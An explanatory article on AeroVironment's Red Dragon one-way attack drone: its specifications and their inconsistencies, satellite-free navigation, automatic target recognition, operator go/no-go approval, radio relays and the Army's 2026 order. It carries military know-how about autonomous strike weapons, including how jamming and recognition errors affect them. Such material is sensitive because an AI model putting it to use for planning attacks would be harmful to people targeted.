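# AeroVironment's Red Dragon attack drone and its autonomous targeting

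## The aircraft and its published specifications

Red Dragon is a one-way attack drone, which carries a warhead into its target and does not return. AeroVironment (AV), an American defense company, makes it, along with small reconnaissance drones and the Switchblade family of weapons. AV announced Red Dragon on 6 May 2025 in a press release, *AV Unleashes Red Dragon*, and showed it the same day at SOF Week, a special operations conference in Tampa, Florida. The US Army placed an order in March 2026. AV promotes the aircraft as "fully autonomous capable", by which it means that Red Dragon can carry out a mission without satellite navigation or continuous input from an operator. Nearly all the published figures come from AV's documents or from its executives' comments to reporters at the launch.

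### One-way attack drones, jamming and human control

One-way attack drones go back about fifty years. *One way attack* (Gettinger, 2023) describes a 1973 American project to develop cheap drones that would circle until an enemy radar began searching for aircraft, then dive into the radar and explode. The project never produced an operational weapon, but by the late 1980s Israel Aerospace Industries had a commercially successful drone of this kind, the Harpy. According to Gettinger, most one-way attack drones are loitering munitions, which can stay in the air over an area while they or their operators look for a target. The rest follow pre-programmed directions to a stationary target.

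AeroVironment's annual report for the year to April 2026 reserves the term "loitering munitions" for the Switchblades and their relatives, and lists Red Dragon separately as its "one-way attack offering". Breaking Defense (2025), however, called Red Dragon a loitering munition, which is correct by Gettinger's definition because the aircraft can spend time searching before it attacks.

Most military drones rely on radio signals to find their position, using global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) such as the American GPS, and to exchange video and commands with an operator. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach a receiver, so a transmitter near the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that the drone miscalculates its position (spoofing). An enemy can also jam the operator's link. Jamming has worked well enough in Ukraine that both sides now fly some drones on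 fiber-optic lines that trail back to the operator, according to TWZ's report from the conference floor, *Red Dragon Highly-Autonomous One-Way Attack Drone Unveiled*. The military calls bad communications DDIL (denied, disrupted, intermittent and low-bandwidth). AV designed Red Dragon to deal with these conditions by doing more of the work on board, using its AVACORE software architecture and SPOTR-Edge computer vision.

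The more a weapon can do without its radio link, the more it matters who decides to strike. A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each strike, and a human on the loop if it can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

### Published figures

Red Dragon is a light electric airplane with long wings. A crew assembles it on the ground and launches it from a catapult. Michael Bigney, an AV program director, described it to TWZ as "more or less a powered glider". This shape is meant to keep it in the air longer, giving it more time to examine possible targets in the area. AV did not design it for reuse, so the crew loses the aircraft even if it finds no target.

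Most of the numbers come from three AeroVironment (AV) documents, all titled *Red Dragon*. The first is a data sheet dated 30 April 2025, a week before the launch. The second is a product page that adds dimensions and some useful qualifications. AV has since replaced that page with the third document, a shorter product page.

| Property | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, complete round | 45 lb (20 kg) | AeroVironment, data sheet |
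| Wingspan | 3.6 m | AeroVironment, earlier product page |
| Length | 2.0 m | AeroVironment, earlier product page |
| Power | Electric | TWZ |
| Range | 400+ km | AeroVironment, data sheet |
| Payload | Up to 10 kg | AeroVironment, data sheet |
| Cruising speed | 24–28 m/s (86–101 km/h) | AeroVironment, earlier product page |
| Speed in the final run at the target | 25–45 m/s (90–162 km/h) | AeroVironment, earlier product page |
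| Setup time | Less than 10 minutes | AeroVironment, data sheet |
| Launch rate | 4–5 a minute | AeroVironment, earlier product page |

Red Dragon cruises at about the speed of a car on a main road, and it relies partly on going unnoticed. AV claims that people on the ground usually cannot hear it until it passes overhead.

AV does not promise that Red Dragon can deliver 10 kg at 400 km, though the table could be read that way. The earlier product page describes the range as "dependent on battery" and adds that a customer may reduce the battery load to increase the payload. The newer page gives a range beyond 400 km only "under certain configurations", though it displays 400 km and 10 kg side by side at the top.

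Range trades off against payload because an airframe of a given size can lift only so much weight, which the battery and payload must share. A flat battery weighs as much as a full one, so an electric aircraft carries the battery's full weight for the whole flight, while a fuel-burning aircraft gets lighter as it flies. Other things being equal, range rises roughly with the battery's share of the total weight. A 10 kg payload is about half the weight of a 45 lb round (assuming that the 45 lb includes the payload, which AV does not specify), so the wings, motor, electronics and battery would have to fit into the other half. Neither the data sheet nor either product page gives a range for a stated payload.

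AV's data sheet leaves the standard payload to the government customer and gives no further detail. TWZ reported at the launch that it was a five-pound warhead, less than a quarter of the weight limit, with some ability to defeat armor. The bay could instead hold sensors or electronic warfare equipment.

### Where the figures conflict

The widest disagreement is about range. In *One-way attack drone swarm has been used on the battlefield*, Taylor (2025) reported from the launch that Red Dragon, according to the company, flies up to 200 km and carries up to 10 kg. That range is half the figure Bigney gave TWZ the same day and AV printed in its data sheet the week before. Taylor gives the 200 km together with the full payload, so somebody at the briefing may have quoted the range of a heavily loaded aircraft. The figure may also be a mistake, and nothing in the article shows which explanation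 is right.

For the range AV claims, 400 km is much better supported than the other figure. It appears in the data sheet, on both product pages and in a statement by the program director, but these sources all come from AV. Later coverage, such as DefenseScoop's *Army buys Red Dragon long-range attack drones*, attributes the figure to the manufacturer, so it adds no independent support.

The stated flight time is also longer than the speed implies. At 25 m/s, the transit speed Bigney gave, the aircraft would cover 400 km in just under four and a half hours, but Bigney put the total flight time for that distance at "about five or six hours". A steady headwind of 5 m/s could explain the difference, since it would lengthen the trip to about five and a half hours. So could an indirect route or time spent searching at the far end. If the longer figure includes searching, the aircraft can fly 400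 km and still have about an hour to search, which matters for mission planning. AV's published figures do not separate transit time from time over the target area.

The data sheet lists a transport case for three aircraft, measuring 81 by 22 by 23 inches and weighing 97 lb. That weight cannot include three complete rounds, which weigh 45 lb each, or 135 lb together. It may be the weight of the empty case, or of a case holding aircraft without their payloads or batteries. At 81 inches (2.06 m), the case is just long enough for the 2.0 m aircraft but far too short for its 3.6 m wingspan, so the wings must fold or come off for transport.

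Army Recognition's *U.S. Army to Field Red Dragon Autonomous Drone*, a trade article on the March 2026 order, repeats this possible mistake. It describes small teams moving "three-aircraft, 97-pound transport cases" to concealed launch points. Two soldiers can carry 97 lb between them, but three complete rounds and their case would weigh well over 135 lb, which would be harder for a team to move on foot.

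The remaining discrepancies are small. The data sheet gives the final speed as "exceeding 45 m/s", while the earlier product page gives 45 m/s as the top of a range. The data sheet also lists five launches a minute, while the product page lists four or five, depending on how quickly people prepare the mission and place each aircraft on the launcher. The product page seems more carefully worded on both points.

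### Beside the Switchblade 600 and LUCAS

AeroVironment already sells the Army a shorter-range weapon, the Switchblade 600. Soldiers carry this loitering munition in its own launch tube and use it mainly against armored vehicles. The Army most recently ordered the current version, Block 2, in February 2026 (AeroVironment, *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems*, 2026). AeroVironment's data sheet, *Switchblade 600 Block 2* (2025), lists a payload of 7 lb (3.2 kg), an endurance of more than 50 minutes and a range of more than 60 km. The range increases to more than 100 km with a "forward pass", in which one control station hands the munition over to another.

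At its normal speed of 113 km/h, the Switchblade 600 would cover about 94 km in 50 minutes, so its 60 km limit probably comes from the control link, not the battery. The ratio between the two weapons' ranges therefore depends on which Switchblade figure is used. DefenseScoop put Red Dragon's range at nearly four times the Switchblade 600's, which is about right for the 110 km given on another AeroVironment page, *Switchblade 600 Block 2*. Red Dragon's range is between six and seven times the 60 km that the Switchblade can fly without a handover.

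Their roles are clearer from the difference in endurance. A Switchblade crew has less than about an hour to find and hit a fairly close target, and the munition can sprint at 185 km/h. Red Dragon is slower, but it can stay up for hours and reach targets far behind the front. It also needs a separate catapult and some assembly, while the Switchblade comes ready in its tube. The complete Switchblade round, including the tube, is the heavier of the two at 68 lb, but the munition alone weighs 36 lb.

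The other natural comparison is LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, which the Arizona company SpektreWorks derived from Iran's Shahed-136. US forces first used it in combat in the 2026 war against Iran. FlightGlobal, working from a Pentagon fact sheet of 12 March 2026, gives LUCAS a range of 804 km and a cost of $10,000 to $55,000. Defence Industry Europe gives about 822 km and $35,000, with a warhead of about 18 kg. Some imprecision is unavoidable. According to Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, the company has not published detailed specifications for LUCAS, only some data for the target drone that it closely resembles.

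On those figures, LUCAS flies about twice as far as Red Dragon with nearly twice the payload. It is also much bigger. FlightGlobal cites an Air Force solicitation for a Shahed lookalike in the Pentagon's Group 3, which covers aircraft from 55 to 1,320 lb. Red Dragon, at 45 lb, falls below that class. Its range is shorter, but a small team can carry and launch it, and it has onboard software for finding a target once it arrives.

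### Design for mass production

Red Dragon is a single-use weapon, so it is useful only if an army can afford to lose many of them, and AV made ease of manufacture one of its main selling points. Taylor reports AV's claim that the aircraft has fewer than 150 unique components, which counts the kinds of part rather than the total number. Using fewer kinds of part reduces the number of suppliers who can delay production. AV also told TWZ that the design makes heavy use of commercially available components, and that a version not subject to the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations might follow, which would make foreign sales easier. The press release calls Red Dragon the first of a family of aircraft with common hardware and software, so later models would presumably share some of the engineering cost.

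Reports differ on how many Red Dragons AV plans to build. Taylor reports that Wahid Nawabi, the chief executive, told reporters at the launch that the idea was to deliver them "by the tens of thousands", but gives no time period. Breaking Defense, covering the same conference, reports that Nawabi spoke of potentially delivering tens of thousands every month. That would far exceed the output of the Russian factory at Yelabuga, which builds Shahed-type drones for a full-scale war and makes as many as 5,500 a month, according to FlightGlobal.

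Nawabi also spoke of a customer wanting "hundreds or thousands in the air" within an hour, from multiple launchers. The launch rate makes hundreds plausible in theory. At five a minute, one launcher could launch 300 aircraft in an hour if the crew had assembled them and loaded their missions beforehand. A thousand would take four launchers working without a pause.

Supplying the aircraft is the harder part, and there is little evidence about it. AeroVironment's annual report, issued a year after the launch, describes Red Dragon as "engineered for scalable production", which describes the design rather than output. The press release, data sheet and product pages do not include a unit price. LUCAS has a published price, and the Pentagon already plans to mass-produce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). Until AeroVironment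 or a customer publishes a price for Red Dragon, outsiders cannot check whether it meets its design goal of low cost.

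## How Red Dragon navigates, finds a target and asks for a decision

Before launch, a Red Dragon crew sets a "target box," the term AV's Michael Bigney used in an interview with TWZ for the area where the crew expects the target to be. The aircraft flies to the box and searches it with a camera. If its software recognizes a target, the aircraft sends a feed back by radio, and the operator answers go or no go. The interview is the fullest public account of this sequence, and AV's documents add some details about the software.

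### Setting the target box

Bigney said the box can be small or big. For a building, it only has to cover the errors in the building's reported position and in the drone's navigation. For a vehicle, it also has to cover the distance the vehicle might travel before the drone arrives. A truck averaging 40 km/h could move nearly 180 km during a 400 km flight, which takes about 4.4 hours. Even during a 50 km flight, which takes 33 minutes, it could move 22 km.

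A crew attacking vehicles at long range needs fresh information during the flight. Bigney said the operator can "always send a new mission" to redirect the aircraft, but this requires a working radio link.

A bigger box also takes longer to search. AV has not published how wide a strip of ground the camera covers. If the strip were 500 m wide, the aircraft would sweep about 45 square kilometers an hour, ignoring turns. A box 3 km on each side would take 12 minutes, and one 10 km on each side more than two hours.

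The AVACORE software runs the mission once the aircraft is in the air. AeroVironment's data sheet *AVACORE* (2025) describes three layers. Adapters connect the software to a particular vehicle's autopilot, sensors, radios and payload, so AeroVironment can change a radio without rewriting everything else. The core executes the mission, and plug-ins can replace individual functions such as route planning or target detection.

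Each mission is a behavior tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that a program checks repeatedly as it runs. AV has not published Red Dragon's tree, but one for this kind of mission might contain the steps "fly to the box", "search until something matches", "send the feed and wait" and "attack". Each step would begin only after the previous one succeeded, and a no-go would send the aircraft back to searching.

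If approval is one step in such a tree, AV could change how that step works without altering the aircraft. Jeff Rodrian, an AV executive vice president, told TWZ that the company adjusts several things in software for each customer, including attack angles and "time for decision making".

AeroVironment's *AV Unveils New AI Capability and Autonomy Kit for Unmanned Systems* (2024) originally introduced AVACORE for reconnaissance drones. Its ready-made behaviors for those drones include searching several regions and following a moving target, but AV does not specify which of them Red Dragon has. AeroVironment's *AV Expands AV_Halo Platform with INSTINCT and DETECT* (2026) announced a newer autonomy framework that also covers strike missions, but the release mentions neither AVACORE nor Red Dragon.

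### Navigating without satellites

Bigney told TWZ that the aircraft gets from launch to target using visual navigation, digital scene matching and hardened GPS. It also uses airspeed sensors, laser rangefinders and a camera technique that TWZ calls "optical float". AV almost certainly meant "optical flow", the standard term, which Taylor used in his report from the same conference. AV does not explain how these parts work together, but the general principles are well known.

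The simplest way to navigate without satellites is dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point and the aircraft's speed and direction since then. An airspeed sensor helps, but it measures speed through the air, not over the ground, so an undetected crosswind of 5 m/s would push the aircraft 18 km off course in an hour.

Optical flow measures movement over the ground. When a camera points straight down, the ground slides across the image at a rate that depends on both speed and height:

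speed = height × angular rate

The angular rate is how fast the ground below passes the lens, in radians per second, after the software subtracts the aircraft's own rotation. A fast aircraft flying high can produce the same rate as a slow one flying low, so the software also needs the height, which the laser rangefinder measures. At 25 m/s and a height of 500 m, the rate is 0.05 radians per second, or about three degrees per second. A constant 2% error in height produces a 2% error in speed, which adds up to 8 km over a 400 km flight.

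Scene matching can remove this accumulated error. The software compares the camera's view with stored overhead images and looks for the place where the two line up. Roads, rivers and buildings help it find a match. Matching is harder in snow or fog, over uniform fields, and where the ground has changed since the stored images were taken. Open water offers almost nothing to match. AV also promotes Red Dragon for maritime use, and on a long flight over the sea the aircraft would presumably depend more on its other sensors.

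A hardened GPS receiver resists jamming. It may use an antenna that suppresses signals from the jammer's direction, or encrypted signals that an enemy cannot easily imitate. AV does not specify its method. The other sensors also provide a check on GPS. If the satellite position and the position estimated from the camera suddenly differed by several kilometers, that would suggest spoofing.

Navigation software usually combines such estimates by giving more weight to the more reliable ones. For two independent position estimates x₁ and x₂, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the standard formula is:

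x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If dead reckoning is accurate to 400 m and a scene match to 50 m, the match gets more than 98% of the weight in the position estimate. Dead reckoning then updates the position until the next match, with an error that grows over time.

AV's documents on Red Dragon give no figure for navigation accuracy. Breaking Defense's *Newly branded as ‘AV,’ AeroVironment unveils new loitering munition* (2025) reports that Nawabi, the chief executive, disclosed test flights in Ukraine against enemy electronic warfare, but it includes no measurements from them.

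### Recognizing a target

Inside the box, Red Dragon uses SPOTR-Edge for automatic target recognition, which matches sensor data to known classes of target. AeroVironment's *2025 Product Catalog* (2025) gives the most detail about this software. SPOTR-Edge finds objects in video, classifies them, estimates their positions on the ground, tracks them and can re-identify them later. The results go to Red Dragon's onboard autonomy software, AVACORE, which controls what the aircraft does next.

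The baseline software recognizes people and various types of vehicles and ships. AV can supply additional models for particular missions, and users can swap them in the field. Bigney's list of possible targets ran from buildings and compounds to small vehicles and trucks. He did not mention people. The catalog doesn't list buildings among the things the baseline software recognizes, so attacking one may require an additional model, or perhaps just its coordinates.

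The catalog lists no function for telling a military vehicle from a civilian one of the same type, or an enemy vehicle from a friendly one. A more specialized model might distinguish some of them by appearance, but both sides in a war may use the same truck.

According to TWZ, the software works from a detailed built-in library of target data. Bigney said AV builds the library from any imagery it can get, whether taken from overhead or at ground level, with infrared or ordinary cameras. He said AV will "manufacture" material to fill gaps. He did not explain how, but the usual methods are computer-generated scenes and altered copies of real pictures.

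Modern recognition software generally uses a neural network rather than searching a "library" of stored photos for a match. Developers show the network many labeled examples, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it assigns the right labels. The network can then recognize a truck that wasn't in its training examples, provided the truck looks enough like the ones that were.

Such a network may miss unfamiliar objects or assign them to the closest class it was trained on, so it could label a piece of farm machinery as a military vehicle. Lookalikes are a problem even with good training data, because an inflatable decoy or a civilian tanker truck may differ from the real target only in details too small for the camera to resolve. Camouflage and damage can also change a familiar object's appearance.

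Manufactured data helps with missing angles and weather, but it includes only the variations its makers thought to add. It may also differ from real images in ways that people do not notice but that affect a network's results. It is probably needed most for rare equipment, which appears in the fewest real pictures. Some of the targets that customers most want to find may therefore have some of the weakest training data.

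### How accurate is SPOTR-Edge?

AV's documents on SPOTR-Edge and Red Dragon do not give an accuracy or false-alarm rate. AeroVironment's *AV_Halo VISION* (2025) is a data sheet for a product that combines SPOTR-Edge with another AI engine, WISARD. It claims detection and classification "in all lighting conditions" but gives no test results. Defense and Munitions' *AV's VAPOR CLE (Compact Long Endurance) UAS* treats AV_Halo VISION as the new name for SPOTR-Edge. AV's current Red Dragon page still uses the name SPOTR-Edge, so it is unclear whether the aircraft has the newer combination.

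The closest thing to a published accuracy figure is for an earlier version, called SPOTR. It comes from Clark (2021), in *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Clark, an Army major, tested the software with technical support from AV engineers, first in simulation and then on a small quadcopter with a wide-angle camera. Three people moved about on three kinds of ground, and the software found these shares of them:

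| Distance from aircraft | Gravel field | Scrub and vegetation | Grass and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 m | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| 30 m | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| 35 m | 66% | 0% | 66% |
| 40 m | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Because there were only three people, each step in these percentages probably represents one person. The software did well at close range, but the project's goal was to detect a person at 300 m. Shadows and vegetation hurt its performance even at 20 m. Limited computing power also cut the detection range by nearly half in simulation, when Clark ran the software on the kind of processor a small drone can carry.

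These distances do not apply to Red Dragon. A vehicle is much larger than a person, the software in Clark's tests is five years older than the version the Army ordered, and a lens with a narrower field of view would put more pixels on a distant target. AV has not published Red Dragon's camera specifications. Shadow and vegetation are more likely to affect Red Dragon similarly, since they hide part of the object from any camera.

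The percentages in the table also measure only the share of people that the software found. A weapon's users also need to know how often it marks the wrong thing. Clark explains that an operator can adjust this kind of software to miss fewer real objects but raise more false alarms, or the reverse.

When targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts wrong. Suppose a box contains one real target and 200 other vehicles, and the software recognizes the target 90% of the time and mistakes each other vehicle for it 1% of the time. On average it would produce 0.9 correct detections and two false ones, so fewer than a third of its alerts would be right. These rates are invented, but they show why "90% accurate" would not be enough to judge the system and why the operator's check is important.

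### Go or no go

Bigney said that when the aircraft recognizes a target, it sends back a feed and the operator decides whether to engage or "wave off and continue searching". He did not specify whether the feed is live video or a few still images. In its press release, AeroVironment describes SPOTR-Edge as helping the operator decide, with the company's DDIL radio carrying the information.

Bigney said the operator has "about a minute" to decide after the aircraft acquires a target, depending on the size of the box and the attack angle. At 25 m/s, the aircraft covers 1.5 km in that time. If it flies straight at the target, it must recognize the target from about 1.5 km away, or farther if it speeds up for the attack. Circling would let it recognize the target later, but Bigney did not mention circling.

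Any delay in the radio link also takes up part of the minute. A 100-kilobyte image would take eight seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second, and a poor link may be slower. The operator then has to compare the image with what they know about the target and look for civilians or friendly troops nearby, and may have only one angle to work from.

One operator could struggle to supervise several aircraft. AV's maximum launch rate is five aircraft a minute. If they arrived at the same rate and each found one candidate target, operators would receive five new requests every minute. If each request took the full minute, five people would be continuously busy. False alarms would add to the workload. AV has not published how many aircraft it expects one person to control.

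### Radio range and relays

AV told TWZ that a direct link from the ground could reach about 40 miles (64 km) in the best conditions, which is 16% of a 400 km flight. At 25 m/s, the aircraft would fly out of range in about 43 minutes. Human approval beyond that distance depends on relays.

Bigney said Red Dragons can "breadcrumb themselves", meaning they spread out along the route and pass messages back to the control station. If every hop were limited to 64 km, reaching an attacker 400 km away would need six relay aircraft. Fewer might be enough, because the line of sight between two aircraft is longer than between an aircraft and a ground antenna. Over flat ground, an aircraft has to be about 200 m up for a direct 64 km link to a low antenna, while two aircraft at that height have a line of sight of about 115 km. If their radios worked over that distance, three relays would be enough.

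Every hop in the chain also has to work at the same time. If each hop had an independent 95% chance of working, a chain with three relays (four hops) would work about 81% of the time, and one with six relays (seven hops) about 70%. Jamming would probably lower these figures, since it can affect several hops at once.

The relays also have to be spread out along the route. A launcher firing every 12 seconds would put aircraft only 300 m apart, so they would all leave direct radio range at nearly the same time. To keep a link, the crew would have to launch the relays separately or have some aircraft wait along the route. If the relays are Red Dragons, the crew will not get them back either.

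### When the link fails

AV has not disclosed what Red Dragon does by default if it loses contact with its operator. The company told TWZ that mission planning includes a "ditch plan". Ditching an aircraft usually means bringing it down deliberately, so the plan may specify where Red Dragon should crash if it cannot continue. It could also include instructions such as flying back toward radio coverage. TWZ could not establish whether the aircraft may attack on its own and asked AV for more information.

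AeroVironment's marketing is unclear about whether Red Dragon needs a person's approval before it attacks. On its current product page, the company says the drone can detect, classify, navigate and engage "without requiring continuous operator control". That description would fit an aircraft that needed a single approval just before the attack as well as one that needed none. The phrase "onboard decision-making" in AeroVironment's data sheet is just as ambiguous, because it could refer to choosing a route.

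AeroVironment has been more open about another of its weapons, the Switchblade 600. The company's catalog lists a mode in which the Switchblade commits to attacking a set of coordinates without communications. In that mode, a person has already chosen the exact place to strike. If Red Dragon attacked without a link, its software might be choosing which object to hit within a box several kilometers wide.

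If the link fails on the way to the box, the aircraft can still search, and the link may return. A failure is hardest to handle after the aircraft has found a target and sent its feed, because it then has about a minute to receive an answer. If the software treats no answer as a no-go, an enemy can prevent attacks by jamming the radio. If it treats no answer as permission, the aircraft may attack something that nobody has looked at.

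## From prototype to Army purchase

In March 2025, AV announced a Pentagon prototype award for a one-way attack drone, nearly eight weeks before it unveiled Red Dragon. A year later, the US Army placed a $17.6 million order for Red Dragons and the equipment to operate them. AV calls the order a production contract and says it is expanding output, but it has not published how many aircraft it has built or delivered.

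### A prototype award under Project Artemis

The award came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military use. On 14 March 2025, AeroVironment announced that it would take part in Project Artemis, an effort to quickly test long-range one-way attack drones. The company did not name its drone but described an aircraft designed for mass production, with AVACORE, SPOTR-Edge and navigation that works without satellites. This description closely matches Red Dragon, so the two are very probably the same aircraft, although AeroVironment's release for the Red Dragon launch does not mention Artemis.

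DIU used an "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from many of the usual procurement rules. The Pentagon often uses these agreements to pay companies to show that a prototype works. They do not commit the Army or any other service to buy the result. AV did not disclose the value of the award.

AV was due to "demonstrate prototype success by the end of May 2025", and the Pentagon planned to use the test data when deciding what to buy. It is unclear whether the drone succeeded. The Red Dragon launch on 6 May does not show whether it did, because it came more than three weeks before the deadline.

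Some aircraft were apparently in use before the tests finished. Jeff Rodrian, the AV executive in charge of the work, said in the March announcement that the drone was "already in the hands of early adopters". He did not identify them.

### Combat and flight-test claims

At the launch, AV's chief executive, Nawabi, told reporters that the system had been "battle tested" with "hundreds, close to 1,000 different flights", according to Taylor. Company officials also claimed that it had faced some of the heaviest jamming anywhere, in "real world" deployments. They declined to say where this happened or who the adversary was, and they named no user and gave no results. The test flights in Ukraine that Breaking Defense reported would fit the claim of heavy jamming, but they do not show that a Red Dragon attacked anything there.

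"Battle tested" could mean several things. Flying through jamming near a front line would test the drone's navigation and radio, even without a warhead. A test of its targeting would also require it to find the right object in its target box. According to Taylor's headline, the drones were "used on the battlefield", but none of the statements he quotes describes a strike.

It is also hard to estimate the number of aircraft from the number of flights. With a single-use weapon, 1,000 flights would normally use up 1,000 aircraft, but test crews may have landed some and flown them again, and the flight total may include earlier prototypes.

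If the figure is right, AV should have plenty of data on reliability. For example, if 800 out of 1,000 similar flights succeeded, the true success rate would probably be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%. But the flights may not have been similar, because engineers usually change an aircraft as they test it. The bigger problem for outsiders is that AV gave a total without saying how many flights succeeded or what counted as a success.

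### The Army's order

The Army awarded its order on 12 March 2026, and the Pentagon announced it the next day. The fullest public record is HigherGov's government contract database entry, *W58RGZ26G0062-W58RGZ26F0206* (2026), which reproduces the Pentagon's notice.

| Term | Detail |
|---|---|
| Value | $17,583,318 |
| Pricing | Firm fixed price |
| Bids received | One |
| Estimated completion | 8 April 2026 |
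| Contents | Red Dragons, battery chargers, ground control stations, launchers, critical part kits, training materials and field support |
| Number of aircraft | Not disclosed |
| Contracting office | Army Contracting Command, Redstone Arsenal, Alabama |

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, AV receives the agreed sum regardless of its costs. Companies are usually reluctant to fix the price of something they are still developing, so the pricing fits AV's description of the deal as production. The launchers and training materials suggest that the Army was equipping soldiers who had not used Red Dragon before. The notice does not specify their unit or whether they would use the drones for trials, training or combat.

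The single bid is weak evidence that Red Dragon beat its rivals. HigherGov classifies the purchase as "full and open" competition, but the notice names Red Dragon as the product. If the Army's request for bids also named it, other manufacturers would have had little to offer.

The Army placed the order under a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for purchases that the government may or may not make later. A similar agreement for the P550, a reconnaissance drone that AV also sells to the Army, cut the buying process from months to days, according to UAS Magazine's *Army awards AeroVironment production contract for long-range reconnaissance drone systems*. Red Dragon's order may have moved quickly for the same reason. There is no public sign that the order resulted from the Artemis tests.

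The estimated completion date was only 27 days after the award. AV could hardly have ordered parts, built a batch of aircraft and delivered them in that time, so it probably already had finished aircraft or a stock of parts.

HigherGov marks the order "Complete", but this does not prove delivery. The Army last modified the record on 18 March, three weeks before the completion date, so the database probably changed the status automatically once that date passed.

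### Why the order gives no unit price

It is tempting to divide the order's value by the number of Red Dragons. But the Army has not disclosed that number, as DefenseScoop noted in a report that also questioned how much autonomy the Pentagon would allow. Even with the number, the division would give the wrong answer, because the same sum pays for everything else in the order:

(number of aircraft × price of each) + cost of everything else = $17,583,318

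All three quantities on the left are unknown, but two prices for other weapons give a rough idea of how much the answer could vary. One reported price for LUCAS is $35,000. On a September earnings call (AeroVironment, 2025), an analyst recalled the company pricing its Switchblades in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". The table uses $200,000 as the high price. Its middle price and the shares of the order spent on aircraft are invented.

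| Assumed price per aircraft | Aircraft bought if they are 30% of the order | Aircraft bought if they are 80% of the order |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | About 150 | About 400 |
| $100,000 | About 50 | About 140 |
| $200,000 | About 26 | About 70 |

The purchase could cover anywhere from a couple of dozen aircraft to several hundred. The total price is too low for the tens of thousands that Nawabi spoke of at the launch. Ten thousand aircraft would have to cost at most $1,758 each, which is not believable for an aircraft of this size and range.

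The quantity may still become public. The Pentagon's March announcement of a $117 million P550 deal also omitted the number of drones. In July, Jamison (2026) reported in *AeroVironment Secures $117M Army Contract for P550 Drones* that AV would deliver 82 P550s for $117.3 million, apparently under the same deal. That averages about $1.4 million each, including whatever support the contract covers.

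### Expanding production

On an earnings call on 10 March, two days before the order arrived, Nawabi told investors that AV was "rapidly scaling" Red Dragon production to meet "anticipated customer demand" (AeroVironment, 2026). AV has long built new products with its own money and expanded its factories before orders come in. This lets it deliver quickly, but it also means that an increase in production is not evidence that orders have grown.

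In AeroVironment's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 29 June, Nawabi called the Army order a "production contract" and said Red Dragon had won "several contracts" over the past year. He said AV had already expanded production and would expand it further, and that he expected "a lot more contracts" in the next 12 months.

The Army's order is the only one of the contracts that AV identified on the call, and it is unclear what the others are. The Artemis award is probably not one of them, because AV won it in March 2025, before its 2026 fiscal year began that May. The others could be small or come from customers that do not want publicity.

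AV also gave no production figure for Red Dragon, though Nawabi said on the same call that the company could build several thousand Switchblade 600s a year. He described Red Dragon as "much earlier in its adoption cycle" than the Switchblades.

AV is building a large factory in Salt Lake City, mainly for Switchblades, and expects to start production there in spring 2027. The factory could make more than $2 billion worth of products a year. On a December call (AeroVironment, 2025), Nawabi said it could also make one-way attack drones, but he did not commit to making Red Dragon there. HigherGov lists Simi Valley, California, as the place of performance for the Army's order.

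Sean Woodward, AV's chief financial officer, named Red Dragon among the products that drove revenue growth in the quarter to 30 April 2026. AV therefore probably did a good part of the work on the Army's order in that quarter. It is unclear whether the Army received the aircraft, because AV books most of its revenue as work progresses, which can be before delivery.

The sums are also small for a company of AV's size. If AV booked the whole order in that quarter, the order would have made up about 5% of the $333 million earned by the group that makes Red Dragon, Switchblade and other weapons. Nawabi suggested in June that Red Dragon could bring in more than $500 million over time, about 28 times the order's value.

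AV has managed that sort of growth before. Nawabi said that its loitering munitions business earned perhaps $10 million to $30 million four or five years ago and now earns roughly half a billion dollars. Red Dragon's one identified order is about the size of that business four or five years ago. But Switchblade sales grew during the war in Ukraine, when the drones had few American competitors, and Red Dragon is entering a more crowded market.

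### Export plans

AV hopes to sell Red Dragon abroad, but it does not appear to have named a foreign buyer. In December 2025, Nawabi said the company was at "the beginning phases" of international sales for several product lines, including one-way attack drones, and that some of these lines, which he did not specify, had no international sales yet. In June 2026, he said he saw significant potential for selling one-way attack drones directly to foreign governments and through the US government. The countries he had named in March (Taiwan, Japan and South Korea) were mainly discussing the Switchblade 600.

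Exports may have shaped the design. An analyst on the December call said that AV originally conceived Red Dragon for international sales, with an open payload bay and no munition. A foreign customer could then fit its own warhead. Nawabi did not confirm or dispute this account, but it fits what AV told TWZ at the launch about a possible version outside the main US arms export rules.

Nawabi said in September 2025 that approval under Blue UAS, the Pentagon's scheme for vetting drones' components and cybersecurity, also made a product easier to sell to US agencies and abroad. It is unclear when Red Dragon was approved. Rodrian had described the unnamed drone as part of the Blue UAS "ecosystem" in March, but an analyst on the September call said that Red Dragon joined the list in August. They may have meant different stages of the vetting.

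Nawabi also expected AeroVironment to benefit, mostly over two or three years, from changes in how the US government classifies drones under its missile export rules. The effect on Red Dragon is uncertain. Under the international Missile Technology Control Regime, the strictest limits apply to systems that can carry at least 500 kg for 300 km. Red Dragon carries at most 10 kg, so it would fall outside those limits anyway, but its range could still bring it under the regime's looser controls.

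### An order without a known program

The Artemis award paid for a prototype and the March 2026 order for a product, but neither establishes that the Army plans to keep buying Red Dragons. A military service usually shows a lasting commitment by creating a program of record, for which it approves a formal requirement and plans several years of funding, normally with its own line in the budget.

In September 2025, Nawabi listed "One Way Attack" among more than 20 programs of record that AV was pursuing. In June 2026, he listed several "marquee program wins", including the Army's long-range reconnaissance program, for which AV makes the P550. He mentioned Red Dragon separately, among products that had received "several additional orders". Nawabi had good reason to announce a Red Dragon program if AV had won one, so its absence from the wins is fairly good evidence that AV had not.

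Two other records provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. HigherGov's entry for the order gives "None" under "Defense Program", but clerks may leave such a field blank even when a program exists. *AeroVironment Red Dragon* (Parsch, 2026) includes the drone in a directory of vehicles without an official US military designation, last updated in July 2026, but the services can buy a weapon without giving it a designation.

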